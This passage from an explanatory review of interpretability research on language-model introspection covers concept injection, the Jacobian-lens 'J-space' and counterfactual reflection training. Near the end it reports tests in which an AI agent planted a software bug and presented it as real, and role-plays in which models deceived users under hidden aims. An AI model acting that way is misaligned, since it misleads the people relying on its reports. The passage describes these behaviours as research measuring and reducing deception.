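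Macar and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Gemma, using weaker injections than in their main experiments. The detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 per cent, so the gap grew about fivefold. This suggests that the trained denials were not the only thing keeping false alarms low, because removing them should otherwise have raised both rates by similar amounts.

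Like Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Lederman and Mahowald saw signs of suppression. When Qwen and Llama answered "no" after an injection, the odds of "yes" in the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times as high as without an injection, then fell in the last layers.

Training can also bring out an existing ability to detect injections. The single vector that Macar and colleagues trained on examples of correct reports made Gemma report many more injections, without any false alarms. The vector is the same on every trial, so the rest of the network must supply the information about whether a particular trial has an injection.

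Fine-tuning improves detection further. Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Africa trained a Qwen model to detect injections, and it found 95.5 per cent of them with no false alarms. Singh and colleagues exclude such results because the training may create a mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general ability.

Denials don't explain all the results, however. Lindsey also tested versions of the Claude models that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals. Some had high rates of false alarms. Others, including the versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, reported injections significantly more often when there was one. A model can therefore have a real ability to detect injections even if it rarely reports them, while a high detection rate can come from a model that says yes whether or not there was an injection.

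### The position in December 2026

*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, December 2026) reviewed a year of this research and repeated the existing experiments on a wide range of models. It examined how accurate reports relate to models' denials of mental states, and how much of the evidence the rival explanations could account for. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and says definitive conclusions are still out of reach, but on balance thinks these explanations can account for much of what looks like introspection and generally undermine the case for it.

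That verdict depends partly on one's prior expectations. Shiller assumes we shouldn't take for granted that current training methods are likely to produce introspection. If so, when introspection and a simpler mechanism could both explain a result, it should count in favour of the simpler mechanism. Someone who expects capable models to develop some self-monitoring, because it helps them predict text or avoid mistakes, could accept the same data and be less sceptical.

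In several open models, injecting a concept affects what the model reports about itself, and a general push towards "yes" does not explain all of the effect. The location test and the circuit in Gemma are the best evidence of this. There is very little evidence that the models represent their own states as their own. The gaslight trials and the questions about other models count against that claim, at least for the models tested this way.

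Researchers don't know whether the same is true of Claude. Shiller considers the leading companies' models the most plausible candidates for introspection, but outsiders can't inject concepts into them without access to their hidden states. This also kept Singh and colleagues from repeating Lindsey's experiment on the original models. Shiller argues that because open models produce similar results without clearly introspecting, researchers inside the companies now have to show that their models are different. They could begin by testing Opus 4.1 and the Claude models released after Lindsey's experiments with the gaslight trials and the question about another model's injection.

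## The internal patterns a model can report and those it cannot

When researchers plant a concept in a model, they know what a correct report would be. A model's description of its ordinary processing is harder to check, because someone first has to find out how the model did the task. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two routes running in parallel. One estimates the sum, and the other adds 6 and 9 to work out that the last digit is 5. Together they give 95. But when the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, then added the tens.

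That is how schools teach addition. The model presumably learned the description from people's explanations, and separately learned to add by predicting answers.

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* reaches a similar conclusion about a model's account of writing a poem. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote six lines about elephants and then described its creative process in six steps. The steps included jotting down ideas, picturing a family of elephants on the savanna and adjusting the rhythm until it felt right. The model did no written reasoning before it replied, so it had no notes and no draft to adjust. Comşa and Shanahan think it most likely invented the whole account by imitating how people talk about writing. One of their reasons is that the steps imply intentions and a degree of agency that a language model probably lacks.

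Some of the planning can be real, however. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku picks a rhyme before it starts writing the line. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", its hidden states already represented "rabbit" and "habit", and it wrote a line leading up to "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit" instead. A model that claims to have planned its rhymes may therefore be right. But the claim still fails Lindsey's grounding criterion if the model would have made it without any plan, as a model imitating human poets would.

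People make similar mistakes about themselves. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour using common beliefs about what influences people, so an observer who knows only the situation gives much the same explanation. On this view, people have access to the results of their thinking but little access to the processes that produce them.

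### Finding the words a model is ready to say

Language models may have a similar division. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the part of a model's hidden states that it can put into words. They worked mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and took their idea from global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to this theory, specialised processes do most of the brain's work separately, and information becomes available for speech and deliberate thought when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read.

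Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to a hidden state would affect what the model writes, either immediately or later. The Jacobian is a table of such effects. Each entry gives the change in one number of a final-layer hidden state for a small increase in one number of an earlier hidden state. The researchers computed these tables for 1,000 texts and averaged them to get one table for each layer $\ell$:

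$$J_\ell = \underset{t' \ge t}{\text{average}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{t'}^{N}}{\partial h_{t}^{\ell}}\right]$$

Here $h_t^{\ell}$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{t'}^{N}$ is the final hidden state at position $t'$, which is $t$ or later. Multiplying a hidden state by $J_\ell$ and then applying the network's usual last step produces a ranked list of words. A hidden state can promote a word in one text for reasons peculiar to that text. Averaging over many texts leaves the words that the state tends to promote across them, and in this sense the model is ready to output those words.

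For example, when the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens lists "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

The lens assigns each word or other token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. The J-space is the researchers' name for the patterns that a small number of these directions, usually up to 25, can reproduce. It has meaningful content only from a little over a third of the way through the network until just before the end, and even there it accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the hidden states. About 25 directions are active at a time, but many of them stand for related words. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six of them at once, and only one or two at any one layer.

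### Reporting, holding in mind and reasoning

In a simple reporting test, the researchers told the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered "Soccer", the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the soccer direction in the hidden states with the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby". This result is to be expected, because the method selects directions that promote words.

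A fairer test starts with a representation that the lens did not produce. The researchers made concept vectors using Lindsey's method and split each vector into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part made up only 6 or 7 per cent of the vector's variance. They then scaled both parts to the same strength and repeated the exchange with each.

They did something similar for unspoken steps in reasoning. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the question about legs changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the matching answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. For a larger set of 90 questions, they also built a representation of each unspoken step without using the lens, and split it into two parts. The table gives the percentage of swaps that worked.

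| What the exchange should change | Lens direction | Part inside J-space | Part outside J-space |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item the model names (new item in its top five answers) | 88 | 59 | 5 |
| The answer to a two-step question (new answer ranked first) | 60 | 61 | 28 |

The part outside the J-space seems to work mostly by reactivating the concept within the J-space. When the researchers blocked this reactivation, its success rates fell to zero and 6 per cent.

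The J-space also contains planned rhymes. After "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" before the model had begun the second line. The model ended that line with "the coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so it also altered the word before the rhyme.

The model has some control over these patterns. The researchers had it copy a sentence about a crooked painting while silently working out 3² − 2. As it copied the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" at some layers and "seven" at later ones. Some of this apparent control is a response to the wording of the prompt. Mentioning a concept put it into the J-space almost as often as telling the model to think about it, and telling the model not to think about it did little to keep it out. But the concept appeared much less often when the prompt described it as irrelevant than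 when the prompt only mentioned it, which suggests that the model can keep a concept out to some extent.

### Processing that stays outside

Much of what a model does doesn't seem to depend on the J-space. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish while the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it continued in fluent Spanish.

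A test of line length gave a similar result. To break lines in the right place, a model must track how many characters it has written. While the model was only continuing a passage, no numbers appeared in its J-space, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model had the count in both cases, but the count entered the J-space only when the task required the model to report it or reason with it.

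The researchers also removed the ten most active J-space directions at each position, except those for words the model was likely to say next. When they did this over a wide range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while performance on multiple-choice questions and sentiment judgments hardly changed. Performance on school maths dropped much less when the model could write out its working, probably because the written steps replaced some of what it would otherwise have to hold internally.

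These results may explain the false account of addition. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. A model might therefore correctly report that it reached 21 before 42, but be unable to report the parallel routes that produced 21. It would then have to base its account of that step on what people say about addition.

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains three pieces by outside researchers whom Anthropic invited to comment on the work. In the first, Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, suggest that the J-space has this kind of blind spot, though they say the evidence is not yet sufficient. Researchers could test this by tracing the addition routes and the J-space in the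 same model, then checking whether the model describes a step correctly only when the step appears in the J-space.

### A partial replication

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, tried to repeat the experiments on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He concludes that the core claims hold and that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results. The individual results were mixed. Swapping directions only weakly affected what Qwen named, and instructions to hold something in mind worked moderately well. Tests with foreign languages and typos succeeded, but the ones on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of experimental mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model.

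For two-step questions, swapping the final answer in Qwen always worked better than swapping the unspoken step, so the model may not be reasoning in two steps. If the directions for "France" and "Paris" are similar, swapping "France" for another country also partly swaps the capital. Gurnee and colleagues had checked for this in Claude and found that swapping the unspoken step took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which is expected if the model computes the step first. Nanda suspects that the questions for Qwen were too easy. For now, the best evidence that the J-space carries silent reasoning comes from Claude models.

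### Training what a model would say if asked

If the same internal patterns underlie what a model can say and how it reasons silently, changing what it would say should also change what it does. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with a method they call counterfactual reflection training.

Researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 begin 10,000 tasks, stopped it partway through each one, and asked it a question, such as what the most honest thing to do at that point would be. To get a good answer, they showed the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document on how Claude should behave, and had it apply the relevant ones to the task. They then removed the principles and trained the model to write the same answer without seeing them. They trained it only on the words of the answer, so the model never practised behaving differently in the tasks themselves.

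The later tests did not ask the model to reflect, but its behaviour improved. In one, Haiku had to write a progress report for each of 27 transcripts in which an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and had planted one in the code. Its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 0 means admitting this and 1 means presenting the bug as real. In 100 role-plays where the model's instructions contained a hidden aim, such as exaggerating legal risks to earn higher fees, its average deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

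After the training, words such as "ethical" and "truth" appeared more often in the J-space before the model began to reply. Removing the directions for these words raised the score for the progress reports from 0.07 to 0.22, but left the original model's score at 0.25. In the role-plays, removing them raised the score from 0.05 to 0.23, which reversed only part of the gain from training.

Nanda likes the technique but notes that several theories of how language models work could have motivated it, so its success is weak evidence about the J-space. Writing thousands of reflections on honesty might make a model more honest through other mechanisms. Removing the directions provides more specific evidence, but it could also make the model less likely to write the words needed for an honest admission. Comparing the technique with training on equally thoughtful passages about honesty that are unconnected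 to the tasks would help separate these explanations.

Training may reward self-descriptions without checking them against hidden states, but here training on the reflections also changed the hidden states and the behaviour. A model's self-descriptions can therefore become more accurate because training makes the model more like the description, even if its ability to inspect itself does not improve.

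### A shared store without reserved parts

The J-space weakens the argument that a model can't monitor itself because all its nodes are used to predict text. It consists of directions in the same hidden states that carry everything else, so it has no nodes of its own, and it was present after pretraining although nobody had designed it.

Other parts of the network seem to have adapted to it. In the middle layers, the next MLP block amplifies the lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, and a small set of attention heads copies them from one position to another. Switching off the top 1 per cent of these heads reduced reports of an injected concept from 54 to 9 per cent, but switching off the same number of random heads did not reduce them.

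In the second commentary, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long caution that the lens selects directions with strong effects on later words, so some of this wide influence is expected. They find strong evidence that some representations are more accessible than others, but less evidence that the accessible ones form a single connected system. Different representations might become available through separate mechanisms.

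A store that many parts of the network can read can hold "spider" without anything in the model checking whether "spider" is right, so such a store is also not a monitor. Signs of something closer to monitoring appear after the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In one experiment, researchers identified which of two outcomes Sonnet 4.5 preferred, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, and then prefilled its reply with the other one. Immediately afterwards, "BUT" was prominent in its J-space. It was much less prominent in the version of the model that had only been pretrained, and after prefills that stated the preferred option or a factual error.

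In 88 per cent of cases, however, the model went on to argue for the option it had not preferred, but after factual errors it nearly always corrected itself or ended its reply. An experimenter who counted only written corrections would have missed the sign of conflict about preferences.

### A word ready to say or a state represented

The lens picks out whatever makes a word more likely, but two results show that the J-space is more than a collection of impulses to say words, such as the stimulated tendency to say "love" in Lindsey's example. One comes from a version of Lindsey's test in which the researchers injected the direction for "lightning" during the user's message and prefilled the reply with a claim to have detected a thought. The model became likely to say "lightning" when it had to name the thought, but not earlier in the reply.

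In the other result, replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the ones for China. A tendency to say "China" would not by itself produce "Beijing", so the replacement seems to have changed the concept the model was using. It worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries, less often with months and animals, and in none of the 48 trials with numbers. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them there in a form that the lens doesn't capture.

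A representation of a spider is still about a spider, even if the model can use it in many ways. Singh and colleagues would also require a representation of the model's own state of thinking about a spider. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the J-space contains such second-order representations or only first-order ones that are easier to access. The lens sometimes lists words such as "thinking" and "focused" alongside the content, but usually does not. The J-space is also not specific to self-description. Suppressing it made models describe their own processing in flatter, more mechanical language, and had the same effect on their descriptions of how a person felt on opening an unexpected letter.

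In Nanda's replication, Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", which are single tokens in Qwen's vocabulary, appeared in the model's J-space when it read puns, crossword clues and other unclear sentences. Pushing the hidden states away from these phrases made Qwen miss puns and rhymes more often. It is again unclear whether the phrases represent the model's own uncertainty or the ambiguity of the sentence. Nanda describes the finding as preliminary.

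The most suggestive evidence of a second-order representation comes from trials in which a model was told not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while copying a sentence. The concept nearly always entered the J-space anyway. In the fully trained model, words beginning with "fail" also appeared there in 93 per cent of trials and "damn" in 82 per cent, compared with 17 and 30 per cent in the pretrained version. None of these words appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. The model copied the sentence perfectly each time, so its written output didn't show that the concept had entered the J-space.

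This could represent the model's own failure, but people often say that trying not to think about something doesn't work, so the instruction alone could have evoked the words about failure. The researchers acknowledge that they have not shown the lapse caused the words. One could test this by using an instruction that sometimes succeeds, such as calling the concept irrelevant, and checking whether the failure words appear mainly when the model represents the concept despite the instruction.

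Dehaene and Naccache distinguish between making information widely available within a system and monitoring the system's own states. They see clear signs of the first in Claude and preliminary signs of the second. They suggest testing whether the J-space represents the model's confidence, its errors and the limits of its knowledge.

Such a test could show how the J-space is connected to self-correction. Probes have often read confidence from hidden states more accurately than models reported it. If the confidence signal usually lies outside the J-space, a model could use it to choose words without being able to report it. Asking "are you sure?" might then bring the signal into the J-space at later positions, much as asking for a line's length brings in the number of characters. If so, the question would supply critical text to continue and also let the model use, in its reply, information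 that it had already computed but could not yet report.
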